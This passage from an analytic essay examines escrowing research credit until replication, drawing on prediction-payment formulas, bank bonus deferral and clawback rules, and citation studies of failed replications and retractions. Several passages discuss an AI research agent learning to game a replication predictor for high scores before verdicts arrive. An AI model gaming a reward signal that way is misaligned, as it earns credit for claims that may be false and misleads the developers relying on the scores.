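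Markets are harder to fool with wording but easier to buy. Many use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price after each purchase. Under the usual rule, pushing the price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs

b × ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.92b

where b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. If b is 100 dollars, the claimant spends 92 dollars. With a 10,000-dollar reward paid in proportion to the price, the move is worth 3,000. Other traders can profit by pushing an inflated price back down, but only if a replication eventually settles the contracts. When few claims face a check, they have little reason to bother.

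Developers could retrain a predictor whenever new verdicts exposed a trick. But with a 90-day wait, the agent in the example could use the same trick in 9,000 claims before the first verdict arrived. Keeping the predictor secret would not help much, since an agent that receives a score for every claim can learn what raises the score.

### Paying early and correcting later

An escrow can pay on a prediction without having to trust it, as long as it replicates some claims at random and uses the results to correct the payments. For a reward of 1, the total payment is

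s + (A/p)(y − s)

Here s is the prediction and y is the replication's outcome, as before. The escrow has the claim replicated with probability p, and A is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Every claimant receives s at once. If nobody checks the claim, the second term is zero and the claimant receives nothing more. If the claim is checked, the escrow adds the outcome minus the prediction, multiplied by 1/p to make up for similar claims that went unchecked.

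Suppose the prediction is 0.6 and the escrow checks 10% of claims:

| | Not checked (90%) | Checked (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that would replicate | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Claim that would fail | 0.6 | −5.4 | 0 |

For the claim that would replicate, the payment if checked is 0.6 + 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4.6, and the average payment is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1. On average, each claimant gets what they would have got if the escrow had checked every claim. The payment is statistically unbiased however bad the prediction is.

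This removes most of the benefit of gaming the predictor. If the claimant with the failing claim rewrites the paper and raises the prediction to 0.9, the payment becomes 0.9 without a check and −8.1 with one, so the average payment is still zero.

The price is variance. For a single claim, the variance that comes from the lottery is

(y − s)² × (1 − p)/p

The first factor is the claim's squared prediction error, so the average variance over many claims is the predictor's Brier score times (1 − p)/p. With 10% of claims checked, that is nine times the Brier score. Always answering 50% gives a variance of 2.25, and a predictor that met the Center for Open Science's target Brier score of 0.20 would give 1.8. With the better predictor, the escrow could check 8.2% of claims instead of 10% and still have a variance of 2.25. A good predictor by current standards would therefore save the escrow about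 one replication in five or six.

Setting s to zero gives the rule described earlier, under which each claim has a 10% chance of being checked, a claim that is checked and replicates earns ten times the reward, and every other claim earns nothing. If half of all claims would replicate, that rule has a variance of 4.5. Even an uninformative prediction of 50% for every claim halves the variance, because it spreads some of the money over everyone.

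The formula works only if the escrow fixes the prediction before drawing the lottery and the claimant cannot influence the draw. It also doesn't correct the replicator's mistakes, since y is the replicator's verdict, which may be wrong.

Collecting the negative payments is the hardest part. A claimant whose claim fails a check must return the 0.6 already paid and owes a further 5.4 times the reward. If the escrow can take back only the 0.6, a failing claim earns 0.54 on average and gaming is profitable again. Checking a larger share of claims reduces the debt. If half of all claims are checked, a claimant whose claim fails returns the 0.6 and owes another 0.6, which a moderate stake could cover.

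Timing leaves a smaller loophole. The claimant receives s now and settles the difference after the replication, so the early payment works like an interest-free loan. At the discount rate used earlier, a claim with a prediction of 0.6 that fails to replicate two years later is still worth about 10% of the reward. The escrow could close this loophole by charging interest.

Noise is an obstacle for an AI agent, though negative payments are not. If only 10% of claims are checked, comparing two directions takes about ten times as many claims as it would if all were checked. Adding a predictor with a Brier score of 0.20 reduces that only to about eight times as many.

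The corrections also arrive no sooner than the verdicts, so for the first 90 days the agent learns from the prediction alone and may get very good at getting high scores from the predictor. A developer can limit this by giving a smaller early reward, such as a tenth of s, and using that number in both places in the formula. The average reward stays correct, and the agent has less reason to seek high scores, but it also learns less before the first verdicts arrive.

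## Deferred bonuses and clawback as a model for escrowed credit

Banks also pay people for results that may look very different a few years later. A trader can sell insurance against a rare market crash and report the premiums as profit every year until a crash comes. Before then, the trader looks as skilled as a colleague who has found a real way to make money, just as a lucky false finding looks true until someone repeats the experiment.

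After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators blamed short-term bonuses for encouraging such risks. They now rely on three tools:

- Deferral means that the bank holds back part of a bonus for several years.
- Malus means that the bank reduces a deferred bonus before the banker receives it.
- Clawback means that the banker has to return money already received.

An escrow for research credit combines the first two, because it delays the reward and cancels it if the replication fails. Rosenblatt's refunds are a form of clawback.

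### The rules in force

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, relaxed its rules on bankers' bonuses in October 2025. Under its *PS21/25* (2025), when a bank awards a bonus to staff whose decisions could endanger it, it must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. The bank must spread the deferral over at least four years and can pay the money in equal yearly instalments. A banker with a £1 million bonus can therefore get £532,000 at the start and £117,000 a year for four years. Previously, the most senior bankers waited up to eight years for the full amount and received none of the deferred part before the third year, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025).

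Clawback lasts longer than deferral. The PRA requires bonuses to remain subject to clawback for at least seven years from the date of the award, and banks can extend this to ten years for senior managers if an investigation has begun. Banks need not defer the bonuses of staff whose total pay is £660,000 or less, as long as the bonus is no more than a third of their total pay.

The PRA settled on four years partly because banks had discovered 70% of recent bad outcomes within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. Banks therefore discovered more than a fifth in the fourth year, when the banker in the example would have only £117,000 still to lose through malus, so clawback would have to cover the rest. The PRA also expects banks to freeze all unpaid awards to anyone they are investigating.

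The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) has similar requirements. As it stood at the end of 2020, banks had to defer at least 40% of a bonus for four to five years, and at least 60% of a very large one. Senior managers of significant banks had to wait at least five years. The directive also bars bankers from buying insurance or making trades that would protect them from losing a bonus.

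The main American clawback rule, Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers all listed companies. A company that has to correct its accounts must recover any bonus that executives received because of the wrong figures. Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) explains that the rule reaches back three financial years and applies whether or not the executive contributed to the error.

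### Why a long wait can backfire

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, show mathematically why putting bankers' bonuses at risk for longer may not make bankers more careful. Shareholders set bankers' pay, and in this model they want more risk than is good for society, because taxpayers will cover part of the losses if the bank fails.

In the model, a manager decides how much care to take over risk, and nobody else can observe the decision. Every year that the bank survives is further evidence of care, so shareholders promise a bonus that the manager receives only if the bank is still standing at time T. The manager takes more care up to the point where

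B × I(T) = the personal cost of a little more care

B is the bonus's value to the manager today, and I(T) measures how strongly survival until T indicates care. Shareholders can therefore encourage care with a larger bonus or a later one. A later bonus costs more, though, because managers are less patient than shareholders. A bonus worth B to the manager costs shareholders B × e^(gT), where g is the gap between their discount rates. With a gap of 5 percentage points, a four-year wait adds 22% to the cost.

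A minimum waiting period acts like a tax on shareholders. It makes the bank safer only if it raises the cost of hiring a careless manager by more than the cost of hiring a careful one. Hoffmann and colleagues find that the result depends on the length of the wait and on the manager's other job offers:

- If the wait is moderate and the manager has good offers elsewhere, care increases. Competition fixes the total value of the manager's pay, so shareholders who want more care have to pay later. Their contracts already meet the minimum, and the rule raises costs only for shareholders who want less care.
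- If the wait is moderate and the manager has poor offers, care may rise or fall.
- If the wait is very long, care always falls. Careful managers need larger bonuses, which cost more to defer.

Adding clawback on bonuses does not help in this model. Shareholders who have to wait until year four to pay a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving until then, and they can convert part of it into salary, which can't be clawed back. Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank, so that they want less risk.

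The same reasoning applies to whoever employs the claimant. A university that benefits from headlines whether or not its findings replicate can still promote people for publicity, even if a funder makes it hold back rewards for unreplicated claims. Similarly, a developer that wants impressive papers from an AI agent can add a separate training reward for them. The research equivalent of capital requirements would be to make the university or developer put up the stake. It would then lose money when a claim failed, and junior researchers would not need savings to take part.

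### How employers responded

Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colonnello and others as evidence that banks adjust salaries and bonus sizes when regulators restrict bonuses. The Bank of England hopes the shorter wait for bonuses will help reverse a trend towards fixed pay, which is harder to cut after a bad decision. Deferral is probably not the only cause of that trend, because EU rules also limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval, and Britain removed its cap only in 2023.

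American companies seem to have responded differently to Rule 10D-1. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper that used data from 2019 to 2024 and found neither a rise in chief executives' pay nor a move away from performance-based pay. Bryce Schonberger, one of the researchers, had expected boards to restructure pay, as they often did after an earlier disclosure rule. The responses may differ because deferral delays every banker's money, whereas Rule 10D-1 costs executives nothing unless the accounts are wrong.

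Companies rarely recover money through clawbacks. In 2024, about 250 companies reported an accounting correction, and only two tried to claw back pay, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025). In a sample of about 30 explanations, the reason in roughly half was that the correction had not affected the measures that determined pay. Gallagher's *Compensation clawback rules* counts six companies that disclosed clawbacks in the first half of 2025.

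Corrections have also become less common. The Advisors' Blog's *Clawbacks* (2026) reports 142 companies with corrections in the first half of 2026, down from 206 two years earlier. The decline would fit with better accounting, and an effective clawback threat should seldom have to be carried out. But companies might also be leaving errors uncorrected to protect executives' bonuses, and it's unclear from these counts which explanation is right. The counts are also weak evidence on whether deferral makes bankers take fewer risks. UK regulators expect shorter deferral periods to help banks keep staff, which suggests they think long ones drive some people away.

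### From bonuses to research credit

| | Bank bonus in the UK | Research credit |
|---|---|---|
| What the payer holds back | 40–60% of a large bonus, but no salary | Prize money, royalties or a grant instalment |
| What cancels an unpaid reward | Misconduct, serious error, a failure of risk management or a business downturn | A failed replication |
| What triggers repayment | The same, except for a downturn | Misconduct or serious error |
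| Who judges | The bank | An independent replicator, under a verdict rule |
| How long the exposure lasts | Four years for malus, seven to ten for clawback | Until the verdict, then longer for misconduct |

The difference between the second and third rows is worth copying. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration Structures*, a downturn alone can justify reducing an unpaid bonus, even if the banker did nothing wrong, but not reclaiming one already paid. Most failed replications are more like a downturn than misconduct, and even the careful lab described earlier had many. An escrow could withhold the unpaid reward after any clear failure, but demand repayment only if someone shows that the claimant invented data or made a serious mistake.

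Losing one reward is not quite enough, because the penalty for a failure had to be 1.14 times the reward before careful work did as well as careless work. After a failure, British banks can cut any unpaid bonus, including bonuses for other years. A claimant with several claims in escrow could likewise lose one reward and 14% of another, without putting up a stake at the start. This only works for established researchers, because new ones have no other rewards to lose.

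Rule 10D-1 is a better model for reproduction than for replication. Under the rule, a company corrects its accounts, recalculates the bonus and recovers the difference without having to prove fault. Similarly, if a reward depended on the size of method A's advantage, and a reproduction found an advantage of 1 point instead of 2, the claimant could return the excess reward without any finding of fault.

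Bonus schemes are a weaker model for who should judge. A British bank decides for itself whether to cut its employees' bonuses, although it must follow a written procedure and let them present their case. Claimants should also have the right to present their case, but there is good reason to leave the decision on escrowed credit to someone outside their institution.

The biggest difference from banking is that a false research finding can stay in the literature for decades if nobody tries to repeat it. Bad loans default whether or not anyone is looking for them, so a bank learns something just by waiting. Some research claims do get tested through use, such as when a new alloy breaks, but in most cases holding the reward for another year without a replication would cost the claimant money and provide no new evidence about the claim.

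### Reputation, junior researchers and AI agents

Even if payment is held in escrow, a claimant who publishes a striking result gains a reputation straight away, along with citations, invitations and perhaps a better job. Similarly, a bank may hire a successful trader from a rival and replace the bonus that the trader gives up by leaving. The EU directive requires such replacement payments to have their own deferral and clawback terms. A university that hires someone on the strength of an unreplicated result could likewise make part of the research budget it offers depend on replication, though the job itself is harder to award in stages.

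Waiting is hardest for junior researchers. Bankers keep their full salary while their bonuses are deferred, and under the EU directive this salary should be high enough that the bank can pay no bonus at all. For a researcher on a two-year contract, credit for publications largely determines whether they will have a salary afterward. The replication result for a biomedical claim could easily arrive after the contract has ended.

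British rules exempt lower-paid bank staff from deferral, and the PRA expects banks to consider cutting the pay of managers as well as the person directly at fault. An escrow could borrow both ideas by releasing a doctoral student's share at once and holding back only the share of the professor who runs the lab. The student would have less to lose from careless work, but the professor would have a strong reason to check it.

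An AI agent has no salary or living expenses, so waiting for a reward causes it no hardship. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, deferring pay is expensive only because managers are impatient, and a developer can train an agent to be patient. The drawback of delaying an agent's reward is the slower learning described earlier.

Clawback is awkward because training has already changed the model by the time a claim fails to replicate. The developer can then give a negative reward or restore a copy of the model saved before the original reward, but restoring that copy would also erase everything else the model has learned since.

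Any money belongs to the agent's operator, so a financial escrow influences the operator. Tomašev and colleagues expect research projects to pass through chains of AI agents, people and institutions, each of which needs compensation for its time and resources. A laboratory that rents out a microscope, for example, has no control over whether the claim is true, so the escrow should pay the laboratory immediately and hold back only the claimant's share.

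### Paying part of the reward early

The simplest remedy is to give part of the reward immediately, as banks do with bonuses, but this favours labs that report many findings, as does an instalment for passing a reproduction. With 60% given immediately, the careless lab would earn about 2.2 times as much as the careful one.

A modest salary for the researcher's time avoids this, because it does not rise with the number of findings. The escrow could also pay an advance and deduct it from the claimant's later rewards if the claim failed. Advances suit labs that make many claims, but someone who leaves research may never repay one.

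Banks also release deferred bonuses in stages, which works less well when checks are rare. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being checked each year, and a check always gives the right verdict. If a check finds the claim false, the claimant loses whatever the escrow can still withhold or recover. The table shows how much of the reward a claimant with a false claim keeps on average, and what the reward for a true claim is worth today at the 10% discount rate used earlier.

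| Payment schedule | Share kept for a false claim | Value today for a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at once, then 10% a year for four years | 91% | 92% |
| 25% a year for four years | 77% | 79% |
| Everything after four years | 66% | 68% |
| Everything at once, with seven years of clawback | 48% | 100% |

The first three schedules hurt honest claimants almost as much as dishonest ones, because the delay affects everyone and few claims face a check. Clawback looks much better, but the 48% figure assumes that the escrow always gets its money back. If it succeeds only half the time, a false claim keeps 74%. More frequent checks would improve all four schedules. Releasing money by date makes sense only if the escrow freezes the remaining instalments when a replication begins, as British banks do during an investigation. Otherwise, a slow replication could finish after the claimant had received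 everything.

### Selling a share of later credit

Impact certificates would let a backer wait for the reward in the claimant's place. They are part of retroactive funding, in which a funder promises to pay for work after it has proved useful. The claimant issues a certificate that entitles its owner to the future payment, and sells all or part of it to a backer. The backer receives that share of the payment if the claim replicates and nothing if it fails.

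Suppose the reward is $10,000 and the verdict is two years away. The careful lab's findings replicate 53% of the time, so at a 10% discount rate the certificate is worth about $4,400 to the lab. A more patient backer with a 5% discount rate would value it at about $4,800. Both sides gain from a sale at any price in between, and a lab that sells half the certificate gets more than $2,000 immediately.

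But backers may not be able to tell good claims from bad ones. The careless lab's findings replicate only 28% of the time, which makes its certificates worth about $2,500 to the same backer. If both labs offered certificates for all their findings, the average one would be worth about $3,200. At that price, the careful lab would do better to wait, unless it badly needed the money. Backers would then be offered mostly the careless lab's claims and would lower their offers to about $2,500. To avoid this, they would have to inspect the work before buying, perhaps by paying for a reproduction.

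Certificates can also undo the escrow's incentive. A claimant who sells the whole certificate loses nothing if the claim fails, so the sale works much like the personal insurance that the EU bars bankers from buying. The escrow rules could limit sales to half of the certificate, for example. Keeping the other half would preserve some of the incentive and show backers that the claimant expects the result to hold up.

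## Whether failed replications and retractions remove credit

Withholding credit until a claim is replicated would add little if researchers already lost their credit whenever a claim failed. Science has no equivalent of the clawbacks that banks use to recover bonuses. After a failed replication, researchers lose credit only if other people stop citing the paper, hiring them, funding the work or believing the claim. Most of the evidence is about citations because they are the easiest of these to count.

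### Citations after a failed replication

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the replication results were published. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a finding is interesting, though they cannot test this with their data.

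Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, but the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Raff also objected to pooling fields that have different citation rates. Raff's model follows each paper's citations year by year and estimates the effect of replication separately for each field. Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated received more citations.

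The objection to the Poisson model is weaker than it looks, at least for total citations, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for extra variance. They also adjusted for the project each paper came from. The choice of papers may matter more. Raff found 139 papers in the data and could not work out why the original analysis had only 80. The three projects attempted 100, 18 and 21 replications, which makes 139, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy probably kept only the papers that traders had bet on in prediction markets, which would leave out 59 of the psychology papers. A citation gap that depends on which psychology papers are included is weak evidence that science rewards false findings.

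The positive result for machine learning comes from Raff's earlier attempts to implement 255 papers. A paper clear enough for someone else to implement is also easier to build on, so it might attract more citations even if nobody knew it had replicated.

Comparing citations between papers is little help in determining whether failure removes credit. A famous false finding could be cited half as often after a failed replication and still be cited more than a dull true one. To measure the loss, researchers have to track how a paper's citations change after the failure.

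Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, and von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, both did this for studies from the Reproducibility Project in psychology. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, studied economics, matching replicated studies with unreplicated ones that had nearly the same number of citations in each earlier year. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, used only papers that had failed to replicate, and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citations.

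| Study | Papers | Comparison | Citations after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schafmeister | 95 in psychology | Contrast groups of various compositions | Little evidence of any change |
| Von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Papers that replicated | 5–9% lower, not significantly different from zero |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics, 111 of them with negative replications | Unreplicated papers with similar citation histories | No evidence of a fall |
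| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology, all failures | The same papers before the failure | 14% lower, with the loss growing over time |

The psychology results conflict less than they seem to. Von Hippel had only about 60 failed replications, too few to distinguish a 5–9% fall in citations from chance. Clark and colleagues had almost four times as many, and they calculated that their method needs about 100 to detect the average drop reliably. But they had no comparison group. If psychologists were losing interest in older experiments generally, papers that failed to replicate would lose citations even if nobody had noticed the failures. Von Hippel's comparison with successful replications removes such a shared trend. The true loss in psychology is probably between zero and about a seventh of citations.

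Some researchers may not have known that a particular study had failed to replicate, because the Reproducibility Project drew attention to its overall result and not to individual studies. The original authors knew, but *Revised*, a blog analysis of the same project (Arslan, 2019), found no significant difference between studies that had replicated and those that had not in how often their own authors cited them.

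Even a 14% drop in citations after a failed replication removes only a small share of a paper's total. The average paper in Clark and colleagues' sample came out in about 2007 and failed to replicate in about 2017. If it received 24 citations a year for ten years and 14% fewer for the next four, it would lose about 13 citations out of 337, or 4%. If the careful and careless labs from earlier lost 4% of a paper's reward each time one failed to replicate, instead of the 114% needed to make them equally profitable, the careless lab would still earn about 2.5 times as much.

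### Citations after a retraction

Retraction, in which a journal publishes a notice withdrawing a paper from the scientific record, reduces citations far more than a failed replication does. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) matched retracted papers with others that had followed the same citation path. Five or more years after retraction, the retracted papers were getting over 80% fewer citations a year than their matches. Coupé and Reed cite two biomedical studies that found losses of 65% and 69%. *Continued use of retracted papers* describes a comparison of equal periods before and after retraction, in which 240 of 250 papers received fewer citations afterward. But *Self-correction in science* found that retracted papers still received about two citations a year.

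Retraction is too rare to make credit for a claim depend on replication. In Lu and colleagues' data, which start in 2000, journals had retracted about one biomedical paper in 7,000. To retract a paper, publishers generally require evidence of misconduct or of an error that invalidates the conclusions, and a failed replication seldom provides that by itself.

After a retraction, authors can also lose citations to their earlier papers, even though nobody has found anything wrong with those. Lu and colleagues followed 1,737 authors, each with a single retraction and an average of 26 earlier papers. When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, the earlier papers each lost 4.7% of their yearly citations in the first two years and 12.5% after five years or more. On average, the retracted paper lost 2.9 citations a year and the author's earlier papers together lost another 2.4.

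When authors reported the error themselves, their earlier work lost no credit. Only 22% of retractions were self-reported, and authors may be more willing to report innocent mistakes than fraud, so self-reporting might not have protected the others. An escrow could still return the stake to any claimant who withdraws a claim, but the deadline should fall before the replication starts. Otherwise claimants could submit shaky claims and withdraw them once the data began to look bad.

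The loss of credit also depends on the cause of the retraction. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that a retraction reduced citations to a scientist's earlier work by about 10% on average. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites a loss of 20% when the retraction involved misconduct. Azoulay and colleagues also found that eminent scientists lost more than their less prominent peers after fraud, but not after honest mistakes.

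A 2019 study by Jin and others, which Coupé and Reed summarise, seems to show the opposite, since it found larger losses for a paper's less eminent co-authors. But Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists across different retracted papers, while Jin and colleagues compared co-authors of the same one. Readers who do not know which co-author made the mistake may suspect the less well-known one.

Retractions seem to do little harm to the authors' institutions. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found no sign that the citation penalty spread to them. A university can therefore gain publicity from a striking claim and lose little when a journal withdraws it, which strengthens the case for making the university put up the stake. The same paper also found no citation loss for related papers by other people, but one of the biomedical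 studies that Coupé and Reed cite found that such papers lost 5–10% of their yearly citations.

Citations that a paper has already received stay in its author's total. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials* reports that several scientists with many retractions were still among the most cited in the world by career total, although only a minority of them were by citations in the latest year. A single retraction is compatible with continued success. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) reports that 3.3% of top-cited scientists by career total had at least one, as did 4.0% of those who were top-cited in 2023. (EASE, an association of science editors, cautions that the author is not always to blame.)

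### Jobs and grants

Publishing careers can end much faster than citations to retracted papers decline. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) linked papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 to their authors' publication records. Of the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. That percentage excludes authors who were still publishing, so the share of all authors with retractions who stopped in those two years is lower.

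Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with similar authors who had none, because many researchers publish for only a few years anyway. Those with retractions stopped publishing earlier, and the difference was larger when the retraction attracted more attention online. Authors within three years of their first publication were much more likely to stop than experienced ones, and authors were more likely to stop after a retraction for misconduct or plagiarism than after one for a mistake. The data don't show why people stopped, so some may have lost their jobs while others may have chosen to leave.

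Over the next five years, authors who stayed after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators than similar authors without one, and gained more new ones. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive on average, but the new ones had more citations. Memon and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to support someone who has corrected an honest mistake, or may expect that person to be especially careful in future.

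Junior researchers are the most likely to lose their careers after a retraction, although they often have the least control over how the laboratory is run. The escrow suggested earlier, which would hold back only the professor's share, would put more of the loss on the person in charge.

These studies all concern retractions, and none measured whether anyone lost a job because of a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that most universities use citations in promotion decisions, so a paper that keeps its citations continues to help its author. A promotion committee could change this by counting citations only for claims that have replicated. Committees would have to apply the rule before appointing someone, because few universities would dismiss a professor whose honest finding later failed to replicate.

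The studies did not track grants either, but grant money is hard to recover because the laboratory has usually spent it by the time a claim fails. The funder can refuse the next application if it knows about the failure, but the claimant has little reason to mention it. A grant that releases its last instalment after replication avoids the problem, as long as the laboratory can pay its staff in the meantime.

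### Belief in the claim

Citation counts do not show whether people still believe a claim, because authors may cite a failed study to criticise it or discuss its failure. However, only 12% of the citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined, all made after a paper had failed to replicate, acknowledged the failure. In von Hippel's sample, fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. That figure is lower partly because it includes successful replications and counts only citations of the replication itself.

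Citation counts understate the loss of credit because they include critical citations. If 12% of citations after a failed replication were critical and none were before it, the 14% fall in citations in Clark and colleagues' data would mean a fall of about 24% in uncritical citations.

In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) tracked citations of four prominent psychology findings, chosen because replications by many laboratories had given unusually clear evidence against them. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly, but most articles that cited an original study did not mention its replication. Of those that did mention it and still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original.

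Such a defence can be reasonable. In the earlier compound example, 27% of the findings that failed an honest replication were true. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several failures in the Reproducibility Project that were invalid because of problems in the replication data. The original researchers found the problems and wrote responses, but nobody changed the official result from "failed" to "inconclusive". A researcher may also cite a paper for its method, or for another experiment that no one has tried to repeat. These are good reasons to cite the original study and the replication together, but they don't justify leaving out the replication, as most authors do.

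False beliefs survive retraction as well. Lu and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which half or more of the citations after a retraction still accepted the original claim. EASE says citing authors often do not know about the retraction. Publicity makes this worse because the most popular papers reach people who never see the correction. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* found that popular retracted articles received about 2.5 times as much online attention as their retractions. The claims also spread beyond research papers into patents, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*.

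Even authors who lose confidence in their work cannot undo other researchers' use of it. In the project behind *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, psychologists published statements explaining why they no longer trusted their own findings. By April 2020, other researchers had cited the articles reporting those findings 1,559 times.

### What automatic notices would change

If people still believe failed claims because nobody has told them the claims failed, notices should help. Von Hippel recommends requiring authors to cite replications alongside the original findings, and making replications easier to find in databases and search engines. In its coverage of von Hippel's study, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) mentions a 2019 feature of the reference manager Zotero that warns users about retracted papers. The DeepMind escrow would extend such warnings to failed replications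 and send them to everyone whose work builds on the claim.

It is hard to predict how much notices of failed replications would reduce citations. Citations drop sharply after retractions, which suggests that a visible warning matters. But a retraction also means that the journal no longer vouches for the paper, whereas researchers can still dispute a failed replication. Notices would probably change how authors cite the paper if they had missed the replication, but have little effect on those who know about it and disagree.

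AI systems that search the literature need these warnings in a form that software can look up. A study covered by Retraction Watch gave chatbots lists of references and asked which papers had been retracted, and their answers were unreliable. Newer models may do better, but checking a database would be simpler than relying on a model's training data.

Notices would also make a wrong verdict more harmful. At present, a faulty replication does limited damage because few people cite it. If an alert went to every dependent paper, a true claim could lose its support within days. The escrow should therefore label each verdict as a clear failure or undecided, and send a correction if someone finds a fault in the replication. It should also not withdraw dependent papers automatically, because a paper with 24 citations a year has 240 after a decade, and many of those will be passing mentions.

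Junior researchers would need some protection. Retractions that attract attention are already the most likely to end careers, and nearly half of the careful lab's findings fail to replicate. If every failure came with a public alert, employers might treat bad luck as a scandal. A notice that described the claim and the new evidence without suggesting misconduct would reduce that risk.

Even effective notices arrive after the researcher who made the claim has received the early rewards. A researcher who gets a permanent post in year three will still have it when the notice goes out in year ten.

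## Drift toward claims that are cheap to replicate

If credit depends on replication, researchers can respond by working more carefully or by choosing claims that are easier to check. The second response could leave science with more reliable answers to less important questions. The argument that this would happen has three premises:

1. Researchers get credit for a claim only after someone replicates it.
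2. Replicators are more likely to check a claim, and to report sooner, if the check is cheap, fast and safe.
3. Researchers choose their topics partly by the credit they expect.

The first premise can hold to different degrees. Nautilus' *We Should Not Accept Scientific Results That Have Not Been Repeated* proposes the strict version, where nobody would accept a finding as true until someone had independently verified it. Most schemes withhold only part of the credit, which would weaken the drift.

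The second premise is plausible because costs vary so much. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and note that the cost of developing one has roughly doubled every nine years, adjusted for inflation. Sequencing a human genome, by contrast, has become thousands of times cheaper. They expect AI to speed up research most in fields where a computer can verify the results. However, in the review described earlier, very few replication reports listed low cost as a reason for choosing a study, though the replicators may have already ruled out studies they could not afford.

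The third premise fits some researchers better than others, because some can change topics more easily. A cell biologist with a laboratory full of equipment cannot quickly switch to machine learning benchmarks. A doctoral student choosing a field has more freedom, and an AI research agent can change topics with each new claim.

### A quick result and a two-year study

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why paying for one task can harm another. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

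In a simple version of their model, a claimant divides effort between quick claims (t₁) and slow ones (t₂). The escrow sees only a noisy measure of each, and pays α₁ and α₂ per unit on top of a fixed wage w. The arrangement is worth this much to the claimant:

w + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½k(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

C is the personal cost of the total effort, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise, and k measures how much the claimant dislikes risk. Both kinds of work tire the claimant equally, so the claimant puts all the effort into whichever has the higher α. An escrow meant to encourage both must pay the same rate for both. But if slow claims are hard to measure, a high α₂ exposes the claimant to a lot of risk, so it may be better to lower both rates. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can even be a fixed wage when one of the tasks can be measured well.

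Suppose a claimant can spend two years on 24 quick benchmark results or on one large study. Both options have the same total value to science, and the escrow sets the rewards in proportion to that value. The chances of a check and the waiting times are invented for illustration:

| | 24 benchmark results | One two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward if everything passes | 24 | 24 |
| Chance that someone checks each claim | 90% | 30% |
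| Chance of passing a check | 80% | 80% |
| Wait for the verdict | 1 month | 2 years |
| Average reward, discounted for the wait | 17.1 | 4.8 |

The benchmark results receive 3.6 times as much reward as the study for the same effort, mostly because checks are scarce. If replicators checked every claim, the ratio would fall to 1.2, and the remaining gap would be due only to the study's longer wait.

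The two kinds of work are equally valuable, so moving effort from one to the other loses no value at first. Total value falls once so many people work on benchmarks that each new result adds little. If the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, an even split is best. With the rewards in the table, researchers would put 93% of their effort into benchmarks, and total value would be 13% lower than with an even split. If replicators checked everything, 59% of the effort would go to benchmarks and the loss would be only 0.4%.

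Heesen's model seems to offer only limited reassurance about this drift. In it, credit-seeking scientists choose the socially best balance between speed and reliability as long as no false result earns credit. That balance still allows some errors, because perfect reliability would take too long. But Heesen counts a result as accurate if it holds up or if nobody tries to reproduce it, so accurate work that nobody checks still earns credit. A strict replication-gated reward gives no credit for such work. His model also concerns how long to spend on a given study, while the drift argument is about which study to begin.

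### Risk and early failure

Averages understate the problem for someone who needs the money. The claimant with the two-year study has a 76% chance of earning nothing, while the one with 24 benchmark results is almost certain to earn something.

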